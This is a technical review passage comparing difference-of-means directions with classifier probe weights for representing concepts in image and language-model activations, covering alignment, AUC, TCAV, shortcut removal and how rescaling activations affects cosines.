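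$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0.05 & 0\\ 0 & 0.21\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}d = \begin{pmatrix}20\\ 2.86\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.14\end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine of this separator with the concept is 0.99. Dividing by the variance reduces the weight of the correlated feature because it is an unreliable sign of the concept. In this example, the separator is better than the difference of means on both scores:

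| Direction | Cosine with the concept | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Concept, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.9992 |
| Difference of means, (1, 0.6) | 0.86 | 0.9934 |
| Separator, (1, 0.14) | 0.99 | 0.9995 |

The scores aren't Gaussian here, so each of these AUCs is an average over the four combinations of the correlated feature being present or absent in the two inputs compared.

The separator's advantage depends on low noise. With a noise variance of 1 instead of 0.05, the two neurons are almost equally unreliable, and the separator's cosine drops to 0.89. The advantage also depends on having inputs with only one of the two features. If the correlated feature occurs in 95% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, the cosine is 0.91 for the separator and 0.74 for the difference of means. At 100% and 0%, both cosines are 0.71, because no input distinguishes the concept from the correlated feature.

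Correlated features are common in real images. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often occur together in these photographs because both are found mostly on men. The differences of means for such attributes point in similar directions, and steering an image generator towards "necktie" can also add a moustache. The paper proposes adjusting all the directions together, penalizing any two that are not at right angles.

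In the two-neuron example, this could work. If half the inputs contain the concept, the correlated feature's difference of means is (0.6, 1). Turning both vectors by equal amounts until they are perpendicular gives the true effects, (1, 0) and (0, 1). But leaving the first at (1, 0.6) and turning the second to (−0.6, 1) also makes them perpendicular, so perpendicularity alone is not enough to identify the true directions. If the true effects of two concepts overlap, making the vectors perpendicular introduces an error.

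The work on CelebA and FunnyBirds checks that the adjusted directions are still correct by monitoring their AUC, which stays nearly the same. This check is weak because, in the example, a direction with a cosine of 0.86 to the true direction has an AUC that differs from the true direction's by only 0.006.

Mutually exclusive concepts cause a similar error with the opposite sign. An image patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so the difference of means for "car" contains the car's effect minus part of the tree's. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* tests this with synthetic patches that each belong to one of three concepts. If the three effects are equally long and at right angles to each other, the difference of means for one concept contains −0.5 times each of the others, and its cosine with the true direction is 0.82.

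The remedy proposed there is to use only patches that have the concept and measure how the activation changes as the concept gets stronger. Trees are absent from every car patch, so their absence can't be mistaken for an effect of the car. Given the true strengths, this method recovered the planted directions perfectly in the synthetic data, while using all the patches was less reliable. The concept's strength has to vary, so the method could work for brightness but not for a timestamp that is always equally visible. It also assumes that, among patches with the concept, the concept's strength is unrelated to the strengths of the other concepts.

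### The assumption that decides between them

The difference of means points along the concept's effect if the distractors have the same average with and without the concept, as they do when they are independent of the label. In that case, given enough data, the difference of means is at least as close to the concept direction as a classifier's direction is. Otherwise, the difference of means has an error that more data won't remove, and the classifier's direction may be closer.

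A small violation need not reverse the ranking. In the brightness example, suppose that stamped photographs are also brighter on average by some number of within-class standard deviations. The difference of means turns towards brightness, while the separator changes little because it already discounts that direction:

| Extra brightness of stamped photographs | Cosine of difference of means | Cosine of separator |
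|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The separator overtakes the difference of means only at about 2.5 standard deviations, which would be a very strong correlation. In the example with the 80% and 20% rates, it was already ahead at 1.5 standard deviations of the correlated feature alone, because that feature is at right angles to the concept. The separator therefore does not subtract it and starts without a tilt.

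Haufe and colleagues would accept a pattern that includes a correlated feature. They say correlated brain processes will appear in each other's patterns, and that this is legitimate because the processes are statistically related. Wilming and colleagues likewise require only that an important feature be statistically associated with the label. By that standard, (1, 0.6) correctly describes how inputs with the concept differ from inputs without it. But it is wrong when measured against paired differences, because adding the concept to an input does not add the correlated feature.

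A researcher who has labels only for the concept can't tell how much of the difference of means comes from correlated features. If the correlated feature is labelled too, the researcher can limit the comparison to inputs that contain it. In the two-neuron example, the second neuron then has the same average in both groups, and the difference of means becomes (1, 0).

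## What did the controlled experiments on image networks find?

If the theory holds in trained networks, classifiers should give a better AUC than the difference of means but a worse cosine, at least for concepts that researchers insert into the images. Pahde and colleagues tested this on seven convolutional networks and two transformers. They took networks pre-trained on large general image collections and trained them further on the skin photographs with timestamps, the brightened X-rays and the synthetic birds.

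### Alignment and separability across networks

In VGG16, an older convolutional network, the researchers learned a direction at each of the 13 convolutional layers. The difference of means had a significantly higher cosine with the paired differences than the support vector machine did, at every layer and on all three datasets. The support vector machine had the higher AUC. The trend was the same in the other convolutional networks, and when lasso, logistic regression or ridge regression replaced the support vector machine. For the two transformers, the researchers compared cosines at one late layer, and the difference of means again had the higher cosine.

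Results from the thirteen layers of one network aren't independent, because each layer computes its activations from the layer before and the images are the same throughout. The agreement between different architectures is better evidence. Pahde and colleagues tuned the classifiers on validation data, presumably for accuracy, and the penalty on large weights that gives the best accuracy may not give the best cosine. A stronger penalty turns the ridge regression direction towards the difference of means, so part of the gap may come from tuning for accuracy rather than cosine.

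The team also took the neurons with the largest entries in each direction and searched for the image regions where each neuron contributed most to the network's output. For the timestamp, the top neurons of the difference of means mostly responded to timestamps, while the classifiers' top neurons included some that responded to unrelated things. Such neurons may help the classifier cancel a distractor, so they are a problem for describing the concept but not necessarily for detecting it.

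A further analysis compared each entry of a learned direction with the matching entry of the true one. In three of the convolutional networks, the classifiers' errors were larger for neurons whose activations varied more, while the difference of means showed no such pattern. This fits the formula for the best separator, Σ⁻¹δ. If the neurons were uncorrelated, the formula would divide the stamp's effect on each neuron by that neuron's variance, giving highly variable neurons too little weight. Unequal variances alone could therefore produce the result, without the classifier using one neuron to cancel the noise in another.

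### Fewer examples, wrong labels and no labels

The tests with fewer stamped photographs and with wrong labels used a late layer of VGG16. With fewer examples, the difference of means still did better than the classifiers. Wrong labels quickly made the classifiers' directions worse but hardly affected the difference of means. Only 1% of the melanomas, at most about 250 photographs, carry a stamp. When a few unstamped photographs are wrongly included in such a small group, a classifier can use their peculiarities to put them on the side of its boundary that matches their wrong label, which turns its direction.

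Random label errors shorten the difference of means without changing its direction. People who label photographs make less random errors, which can change the direction. Suppose they confuse rulers with timestamps, so that a share p of the photographs labeled "stamped" contain a ruler instead. The difference of means is then (1 − p) times the stamp's effect plus p times the ruler's. If the two effects are equally long and at right angles, the cosine with the true direction is 0.97 for p = 0.2 and 0.83 for p = 0.4.

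Pahde and colleagues also tried CRAFT, a method that needs no concept labels. It collects activations from many images and approximates each one as a sum of a few shared directions with non-negative strengths. The best of these directions had a higher cosine with the timestamp's effect than the support vector machine's direction, but a lower one than the difference of means. One likely reason is that CRAFT's directions are fitted to reconstruct the activations, and cancelling distractors does not improve the reconstruction.

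The comparison makes CRAFT look better than it would in practice, because finding its best direction required the ground truth. Without the ground truth, Pahde and colleagues point out, someone has to inspect all the directions by eye, and possibly none of them represents the timestamp.

Unsupervised methods also have a more general problem, which is that the concepts they find may not reproduce the network's outputs. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) test for this in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, without using ground-truth directions. They multiply each concept's score by the importance the method assigns to it, add up the results, and compare the total with the network's real output for every class. Many methods that produce convincing pictures do poorly on this test.

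Kumar and Ahuja also checked the tests by running them on explanations made of random concepts, which should score badly. One earlier test trains an extra neural network to rebuild the activations from the concept scores. In one version of this test, a perfect explanation got a top-1 accuracy of 9% and a completely random one got 97.6%. But Kumar and Ahuja's own measure evaluates a whole set of concepts at once, so a set that reproduces the outputs poorly could still contain an accurate timestamp direction.

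### Does the network use the concept?

A better cosine is only worth having if it improves something that researchers do with the direction. One such use is Kim and colleagues' sensitivity test, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Let f̃ be the network's output for one class, as a function of the activation. The sensitivity for an image x is

$$S(x) = \nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h$$

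The gradient ∇ₐf̃ lists how fast the output rises when each entry of the activation increases, so S(x) is the rate at which the output rises along h. The TCAV score is the share of images with the concept for which this rate is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images in } X^+ \text{ with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in } X^+}$$

where X⁺ is the set of images with the concept. A score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has little influence on the class. A higher score suggests that it counts in favour of the class, and a lower one that it counts against.

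The TCAV score uses only the sign of S(x), so a tilted direction affects the score only when it flips that sign. Suppose the output rises by 1 per unit along the true direction and falls by 1 per unit along the part of the learned direction perpendicular to it. With a cosine of 0.6, S = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and TCAV counts the image as evidence that the concept lowers the output. With a cosine of 0.9, S = 0.9 − 0.44 = 0.46, and the sign is right. If the output doesn't respond to the perpendicular part at all, any positive cosine gives the right sign.

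To check a TCAV score, researchers need to know whether the network really uses the concept. They can know this with the synthetic birds, because only the defining part identifies the class. Pahde and colleagues computed the score for each class and its defining part, then averaged |TCAV − 0.5| over the ten classes, which gives a value of at most 0.5.

In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means reached 0.5 but the classifiers did not, even though most of them had an accuracy above 0.9 on images they hadn't seen. A researcher who checked only accuracy would have trusted the classifiers and so underestimated how much the network depends on an essential part.

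Maps of the sensitivity across each image show how this happens. For some birds in VGG16, the support vector machine's direction gave positive sensitivity on the wing and negative sensitivity scattered elsewhere. The negative values outweighed the positive ones, so the image counted as negative. Some of the error therefore comes from outside the wing.

All the methods scored a perfect 0.5 in ResNet18, and ResNeXt50 and ReXNet100 behaved similarly. The sensitivity in ResNet18's last convolutional layer spreads over all 49 positions of the grid instead of staying on the part, so scattered noise is less likely to change the sign of the total. A direction with a worse cosine can give exactly the same TCAV score.

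Despite their error, the classifiers would usually still have given the right answer to someone who only wanted to know whether the network responds to the part. Pahde and colleagues relearned each direction 500 times from random subsets of the examples and tested whether the scores differed from 0.5. With few exceptions they did, for every method.

Two features of the test limit what we can conclude from a perfect score. Taking the absolute value hides the sign, so a direction that gives negative sensitivity for every image also gets 0.5. The defining part is also correlated with the class, so the difference of means between birds with and without the part is largely the difference between that class and the others. Near the end of the network, moving an activation towards the average of a class will usually raise the output for that class, even if the movement includes much besides that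 part. A useful control would be a part that the class doesn't depend on, such as the tail in a class defined by its beak, where the correct raw score is 0.5. Pahde and colleagues' two-dimensional toy experiment did include a concept that the classifier ignores.

### Removing a shortcut

Another use of concept directions is to stop a network from relying on something it shouldn't, such as the timestamp. Pahde and colleagues use a version of Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) that retrains the network with an extra penalty:

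$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\bigl(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h\bigr)^2$$

L_class is the usual loss for wrong diagnoses. The second term penalizes the squared sensitivity along h, with λ setting the strength of the penalty, so retraining makes the output respond less to movement in that direction. If h doesn't match the direction of the timestamp's effect, retraining makes the network less sensitive to something else instead.

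They then tested the networks on clean photographs and on a biased test set, in which every photograph has a stamp. An attribution method, which divides the prediction among the pixels, gave the share of relevance that fell on the stamp. They also computed |TCAV − 0.5| along the true paired differences, to see how much sensitivity was left. These are the results for VGG16 and the timestamp:

| Direction used for retraining | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, biased | Relevance on the stamp | Remaining sensitivity |
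|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Lasso | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Ridge regression | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Stamping every photograph lowers the uncorrected network's accuracy by 54 percentage points. Retraining with the difference of means recovers 41 of those points but loses 2 on clean photographs, while the best classifier recovers 9. Pahde and colleagues list the penalty strengths in an earlier version of the paper, which reports the same accuracies. All five methods used λ = 10⁷ here, so a larger λ doesn't explain the gap. However, the penalty also grows with the squared length of h, so the comparison is fair only if the vectors were equally long.

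This is the most favourable result for the difference of means. The next table gives the accuracy on the biased test sets for all four networks in the main comparison. Each cell gives the accuracy with no correction, with the best of the four classifiers, and with the difference of means, in that order.

| Network | Brightened X-rays | Timestamps | Real band-aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.50 / 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.37 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.78 / 0.79 |
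| ResNet50 | 0.48 / 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.83 / 0.83 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.46 / 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Vision transformer | 0.38 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.82 |

For the two inserted concepts, the difference of means outperformed the best classifier in six of eight cases, and Pahde and colleagues mark four of those six differences as statistically significant. The comparison is demanding because nobody knows beforehand which classifier will be best. Logistic regression did well in most of these cases, while lasso and ridge regression often made little difference.

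The table leaves out accuracy on clean images. On the X-rays, the support vector machine raised VGG16's biased accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 but lowered its clean accuracy from 0.78 to 0.69. The difference of means left clean accuracy at 0.78. The support vector machine's direction may include features that the network needs for estimating bone age, which the penalty would suppress along with the brightness.

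### Where the advantage is small or absent

In the vision transformer, the difference of means and logistic regression performed almost equally well. Neither reduced the timestamp's relevance, which was 0.15 before retraining and 0.16 after. Retraining with the support vector machine lowered biased accuracy from 0.67 to 0.61 and raised the timestamp's relevance to 0.22. The team corrected the transformer at its last fully connected layer and the other networks at one of their last three convolutional layers, so either the architecture or the type of layer could explain why the transformer's results differed.

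For real band-aids, hardly any method changed the accuracy. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to band-aids having little effect on ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0. But pasting in a band-aid lowered the transformer's accuracy by 7 points and VGG16's by 8, and no method recovered any of the lost points. A pasted band-aid can cover part of the mole, and retraining cannot recover what it hides. In the earlier version of the paper, Pahde and colleagues also warn that the automatic masks used for the pasting are error-prone. The relevance scores do show some benefit. In VGG16, the share of relevance on the band-aid fell from 0.51 to 0.31 with the difference of means and to 0.43 with the best classifier.

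The earlier version includes ResNet18, which gave mixed results. On the X-rays, logistic regression reached a biased accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may correlate with the brightness direction. On the timestamps, the difference of means had the higher biased accuracy, 0.73 compared with 0.60, but clean accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

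The two versions also report different results for EfficientNet-B0 on the X-rays, although the uncorrected network has the same accuracy in both. In the earlier version, the difference of means reached 0.61 and the best classifier 0.50, while in the final version both reached 0.75. In the earlier experiment, three of the four classifiers used the strongest penalty in the search range, so a stronger one might have helped them. The size of the advantage evidently depends on how the retraining is done as well as on the direction.

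The remaining sensitivity is the least convincing of the outcome measures because it uses the ground-truth direction. The closer h is to that direction, the more directly the penalty reduces the measured quantity, so a direction with a high cosine has an advantage. Even so, on the timestamps the difference of means didn't have the lowest remaining sensitivity in any of the three convolutional networks, and in the vision transformer it tied with three of the classifiers. In EfficientNet-B0, for example, the remaining sensitivity was 0.05 with the difference of means and 0.02 with logistic regression, although the difference of means gave the better biased accuracy.

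This measure is also a poor guide to how much a network relies on the stamp. In the uncorrected ResNet50 it was 0.04, close to "no influence", even though stamping the photographs cut accuracy from 0.85 to 0.51. TCAV counts the signs of the sensitivities and ignores their size, so the measure would be 0 if half of the photographs had large positive sensitivities and the other half had tiny negative ones. Accuracy on the biased test set doesn't have this problem and doesn't require a concept direction.

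The standard errors of the accuracies, about 0.01 in the earlier version, are roughly what the test set sizes alone would produce, so they probably don't include variation from retraining the network. A lead of 0.02 is therefore weak evidence, but VGG16's lead of 0.32 on the timestamps is hard to explain by chance.

These experiments support the idea that alignment matters for correction in convolutional networks, but only indirectly, because they compare a few learning methods that differ in more than their cosine. A more direct test would mix the support vector machine's direction and the difference of means in varying proportions, scale the mixtures to equal length, and retrain the same network with each. If alignment matters, biased accuracy should rise steadily with the cosine. Sadeghi and Becker's steering experiment on language models had a similar design.

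### When classifier weights may be better

Pahde and colleagues recommend the difference of means for some uses, but argue that classifier weights are better for post-hoc concept bottleneck models. These models replace the end of a network with two simpler steps. They first compute a score for each concept in a list by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction, then use a linear classifier to predict the class from the scores. The scores need to show accurately whether each concept is present, and the final classifier can adjust for tilted directions.

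The size of the improvement probably depends on the list of concepts. In the earlier two-neuron example, the score along the difference of means contained brightness, which the support vector machine removed by subtracting the second neuron. If another concept's score also contains brightness, the final classifier can do the subtraction itself, so the support vector machine helps less. People are also supposed to read the concept scores as reasons for the prediction, so accuracy isn't the model's only goal. If the "band-aid" score partly responds to signs of a benign mole, it may improve the diagnosis while giving a false reason for it.

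### Evidence from other groups

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared the two methods on ordinary photographs and found that logistic regression did better than the difference of means. This is a partial check on the results above. It doesn't contradict the alignment results, because they had no paired differences from which to compute a cosine. The datasets also differ in an important way, which is how often the concept occurs with other features of the image. A program adds the timestamps and the brightness, so they have little reason to occur with anything other than the class. Objects in ordinary photographs tend to appear in typical surroundings, which the difference of means also picks up.

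A comparison of methods also can't reveal the problem that Nicolson and colleagues found with the choice of counterexamples. If every method learns from the same badly chosen counterexamples, all of the directions may represent the wrong concept, whichever method ranks highest. Paired differences would expose this error for an inserted timestamp, but there are no pairs to check against for "malignant".

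## Does the cosine depend on how the activations are scaled?

The cosine between a probe weight vector and a paired difference depends on the units of the activations. The probe's AUC does not. To see this, rewrite every activation a as a′ = Ma, where M is any invertible matrix. A paired difference is one activation minus another, so it becomes δ′ = Mδ. The probe weights have to change the opposite way to give the same scores, so w becomes w′ = M⁻ᵀw (the inverse of M, transposed, times w):

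$$w'\cdot a' = w^{\top}M^{-1}M\,a = w\cdot a$$

Each photograph's score stays the same, so the AUC does too. The numerator of the cosine, w·δ, is also unchanged, but the lengths in the denominator change.

In the brightness example, the stamp's effect is δ = (1, 0) and the best separator is w = (1, −0.909). Rescaling only the second neuron gives:

| Second neuron | δ | Equivalent weights | Cosine | AUC |
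|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 10 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.091) | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| Unchanged | (1, 0) | (1, −0.909) | 0.74 | 0.989 |
| Divided by 10 | (1, 0) | (1, −9.09) | 0.11 | 0.989 |

Across these scalings, the angle between the same detector w and the same stamp δ ranges from 5 to 84 degrees. Only the sign of the cosine is sure to stay the same, because rescaling doesn't change w·δ. If w·δ is positive, some choice of M makes the cosine exactly 1, and other choices bring it arbitrarily close to 0.

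### Whether the units are arbitrary

Training gives each neuron a particular scale, but networks with different scales can compute exactly the same outputs. Many image networks replace negative values with zero, and multiplying a neuron's value by 10 before this step multiplies the result by 10. Dividing the next layer's weights on that neuron by 10 then keeps every diagnosis the same, but the cosine in the example rises from 0.74 to 0.996. Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity that changes in this way is a property of one set of parameters, not of the function the network computes.

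How much we can transform activations without changing the model's output depends on where we read them. In the attention layers of a language model, dot products between "query" and "key" vectors determine how much each token draws on the others. A matching change to the queries can cancel any invertible matrix applied to the keys, so cosines between keys have no fixed meaning. Researchers usually look for concept directions in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and this particular change does not affect it.

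One objection is that researchers study a particular network, and its cosines are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they say that broader claims require showing that the geometry is stable across training runs. Pahde and colleagues' experiments offer some support of this kind, since the difference of means had the higher cosine in several architectures, each with its own units.

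### Weights and differences

If the difference of means has a cosine of 1 with the true effect, it keeps that cosine in any units, because both are differences between activations and M acts on them in the same way. A classifier's weight vector is not a difference between activations, so if it has a cosine of 1 with the true effect, that cosine usually falls when the units change.

A cosine below 1 depends on the units even when both directions are differences between activations. When a correlated feature shifted the difference of means to (1, 0.6), its cosine with (1, 0) was 0.86. Multiplying the second neuron's activations by 10 lowers the cosine to 0.16, and dividing them by 10 raises it to 0.998.

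Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert weights into a displacement consistently in all units without an additional input, such as an inner product (a rule for computing lengths and angles, like the ordinary dot product). Haufe and colleagues' conversion from a filter to a pattern works because it uses the covariance of the activations, Σₓ. In the new units this covariance is MΣₓMᵀ, and multiplying it by M⁻ᵀw gives MΣₓw, so the pattern is multiplied by M, as a displacement should be.

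The same problem affects sensitivity tests. The gradient of the network's output rescales like a weight vector, so its dot product with an activation difference is the same in any units, but its dot product with probe weights isn't. Suppose the output rises by 1 per unit of either neuron. The sensitivity is then 1 along δ and 1 − 0.909 = 0.09 along w. If we divide the second neuron's values by 10, the gradient becomes (1, 10) and the weights become (1, −9.09). The sensitivity along δ is still 1, but along w it is −90. TCAV counts the signs of sensitivities, so its result for this photograph would change from positive to negative even though the network's outputs are unchanged.

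When researchers use the difference of means as a detector, its AUC depends on the units of the activations. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 also multiplies that component of the difference of means by 10, but a detector's weight on that neuron must be divided by 10 to keep its scores the same. In the example with the correlated feature, the direction (1, 0.6) has an AUC of 0.993. If we multiply the second neuron's activations by 10 and recompute the difference of means, we get (1, 6), which relies almost entirely on the correlated feature, and the AUC falls to 0.81.

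### What happens when researchers rescale

Pahde and colleagues first tested scaling in two-dimensional toy data by multiplying the activation of the neuron carrying the concept by 1,000. They prove that this shrinks that neuron's weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by a factor of 1,000, while its entry in the difference of means grows by 1,000, as the true effect does. A tiny sampling error in the other regression weight can then put the direction far off. For example, weights of (1, 0.01), which are about half a degree off, become (0.001, 0.01), which are 84 degrees off.

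They then centred the activations of trained networks, divided each neuron's activations by their maximum, or did both before learning the directions. Classifiers aligned better with the true direction after rescaling, a step that researchers often skip. One likely reason is that rescaling makes the neurons' variances more equal, so the classifier underweights the high-variance ones less. The difference of means still had a higher cosine than the classifiers under every kind of preprocessing.

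Pahde and colleagues describe the difference of means as invariant to preprocessing. This is exactly true if we convert it back to the original units, because computing it on rescaled activations and then undoing the rescaling gives the same vector. But its cosine can still change in the rescaled units if it is not perfectly aligned with the true direction, as with (1, 0.6).

The most common remedy is to standardise the activations by dividing each neuron by its standard deviation. The cosine is then the same whether the second neuron was originally multiplied by 10 or divided by 10. This removes the ambiguity for layers where the only arbitrary choice is the scale of each neuron.

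But standardising replaces the network's units with a convention that depends on which standard deviation we divide by. In the brightness example, both neurons have the same within-class standard deviation, so dividing by it leaves the cosine at 0.74. Dividing by the standard deviation over all photographs, half of them stamped, gives 0.80. Standardising can also magnify a nearly inactive neuron until its noise counts as much as a strong signal in another neuron. It doesn't remove the ambiguity when M can mix neurons.

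Whitening goes further by transforming the activations by Σ^{-1/2}, so that they vary equally in every direction within a class. The stamp's effect and the best separator then both become Σ^{-1/2}δ, and their cosine is 1. The 42-degree tilt disappears, though neither the network nor the detector has changed. The cosine after whitening therefore doesn't show whether the original weights would work as a steering vector. Adding them to the original activations still moves the second neuron, which the stamp doesn't affect.

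### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look for an inner product that reflects the meaning of concepts. They work with the last layer of a language model, which has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of each word is

$$P(y \mid \text{text}) \propto e^{\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)}$$

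Replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities the same. Training depends only on these probabilities, so it can't determine A, but the ordinary dot product between two word vectors can change with A.

Park and colleagues choose an inner product by adding the requirement that two concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. English versus French and male versus female are an example, because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). English versus French and English versus Russian don't meet this condition, because a word can't be switched to French and Russian independently.

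They call an inner product with this property causal and prove that, given enough independent concepts, it turns readouts into displacements. The difference γ("queen") − γ("king") is a readout because its dot product with λ gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king". The causal inner product turns this difference into a displacement of λ that changes the word's gender but not, for example, its language.

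To estimate it, they assume that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that knowing a randomly chosen word is French reveals little about its gender. For a readout γ̄, the matching displacement is then

$$\bar\lambda = \operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma$$

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors. The assumption doesn't determine the inner product completely. One free number remains for each dimension, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they set them all to 1.

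They tested this on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles under the estimated inner product, but related ones, such as different verb forms, were not. They also added the male-to-female displacement to the vector for "Long live the". As they increased the strength of the displacement, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. In another test, the displacement raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but left the odds of "King" over "king" roughly the same.

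*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Directions in high dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and Yao and colleagues also note the argument that whitening alone can produce this pattern. Right angles are therefore weak evidence for this particular inner product. The steering results are better evidence because they depend on the model's outputs.

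The method needs word vectors, which is a more basic limitation for timestamps in an image network. Park and colleagues do not address the activations of intermediate layers. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same inner product, again for word vectors and the text vectors they multiply.

### The covariance-weighted cosine

Ying and colleagues compare two probes instead of a probe and a displacement. Suppose a researcher trained a probe u on one dataset and wants to know how well it will work on another, the target. They train a reference probe v on the target data and compute

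$$c(u,v) = \frac{u^{\top}\Sigma_x v}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma_x u}\;\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma_x v}}$$

where Σₓ is again the total covariance, here of the target activations. The numerator is the covariance between the scores u·a and v·a, so c is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. Since scores don't depend on units, neither does c.

The ordinary cosine counts differences between two probes equally in every direction. But if the target activations hardly vary in some direction, the probes can have very different weights there and still give almost identical scores. The covariance weighting makes these differences count less.

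An earlier study of truthfulness had found that this cosine predicts a probe's AUC on the target almost linearly. Ying and colleagues explain why. Let the classes be balanced, with means d apart and within-class covariance Σ. The total covariance is then Σₓ = Σ + ¼ddᵀ. Let the reference be the best separator, v = Σ⁻¹d, with signal-to-noise ratio s_max, and scale u so that its scores have a within-class variance of 1. Its own signal-to-noise ratio is then s = u·d, and the three parts of the formula are

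$$u^{\top}\Sigma_x v = s\left(1+\tfrac14 s_{\max}^2\right),\qquad u^{\top}\Sigma_x u = 1+\tfrac14 s^2,\qquad v^{\top}\Sigma_x v = s_{\max}^2\left(1+\tfrac14 s_{\max}^2\right)$$

Putting them together gives the closed form:

$$c = \frac{s}{s_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{1+\frac14 s_{\max}^2}{1+\frac14 s^2}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}} \quad\text{as } s_{\max}\to\infty$$

If the scores are Gaussian within each class, the AUC is Φ(s/√2). Both c and the AUC therefore depend on s, and both level off as s grows. The last column below shows how much the AUC rises per unit of c since the row above, when s_max is very large:

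| s | c | AUC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.638 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.760 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.921 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.983 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 0.23 |

The slope is nearly constant up to about c = 0.7, because the two curves flatten at similar rates. Beyond that, the AUC levels off faster, since it can't exceed 1. The theoretical slope at s = 0 is 1/√π ≈ 0.56 for every target with a large s_max, so results from different datasets fall near the same line.

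### How well it predicts AUC

Ying and colleagues tested this on 24 datasets: ten about truthfulness, six about gender, and eight general language tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. They trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset and tested it on the others in its group. They split each target dataset in half, used one half to compute Σₓ and the reference probe, and measured AUC on the other half.

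The table gives R², the share of the variation in AUC that a straight line explains. The last column uses each neuron's variance but ignores correlations between neurons. This is the same as taking the ordinary cosine of the weights after standardising.

| Model and datasets | Covariance-weighted cosine | Ordinary cosine | Standardised neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 | 0.438 |
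| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 | 0.438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 | 0.717 |

The 70B results in the table come from layer 33. In three other layers, the covariance-weighted cosine had an R² between 0.963 and 0.990 on truthfulness. Standardising helped only Qwen, and only slightly, so the correlations between neurons are essential.

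The closed form also predicts when the line should break down, and Ying and colleagues checked four cases:

- With the within-class covariance Σ in place of Σₓ, the cosine becomes exactly s/s_max, which doesn't level off as the AUC does. R² fell from 0.98 to 0.83.
- With a difference of means as the reference instead of a classifier, R² fell to 0.79.
- In synthetic data with s_max between 0.1 and 2, each dataset followed a line with its own slope, and a single line through all of them had an R² of 0.67.
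- In synthetic data where the share of positives ranged from 50% down to 0.4%, R² was 0.84. This case would matter for a concept as rare as the timestamps.

The language-model datasets all have an s_max above 20, which would place them on the common line, but these values are probably too high. Ying and colleagues computed them on the same half of the data that they used to train the reference. An activation in the 70B model has 8,192 entries, and that half contains at most about 4,000 examples, so the estimated covariance has many directions with almost no variance, which can inflate s_max. Their probes exceed an AUC of 0.95 on their own tasks, but an AUC of 0.95 requires an s of only 2.3. The explanation for why all the datasets share one slope depends on these s_max values, though the R² values do not.

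The method is also less practical because it needs labelled target data to train the reference. When s_max is large, the reference's scores almost reproduce the labels, and s/√(4 + s²) is exactly the correlation between u's scores and a balanced 0-or-1 label. The finding is then essentially that a probe's correlation with the labels on one half of the data predicts its AUC on the other half. A researcher with those labels could measure the AUC directly. Ying and colleagues suggest learning the reference without labels in future work, which would make the prediction more useful.

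### Detection again, not alignment

Ying and colleagues propose their measure as an alternative to the ordinary cosine, including for comparing steering vectors. For comparing detectors, the evidence supports it. But it can't replace alignment with a paired difference, as the brightness example shows:

| Direction | Ordinary cosine with the stamp's effect | Covariance-weighted cosine with the best separator | AUC |
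|---|---|---|---|
| True effect, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.830 |
| Full subtraction, (1, −1) | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.987 |
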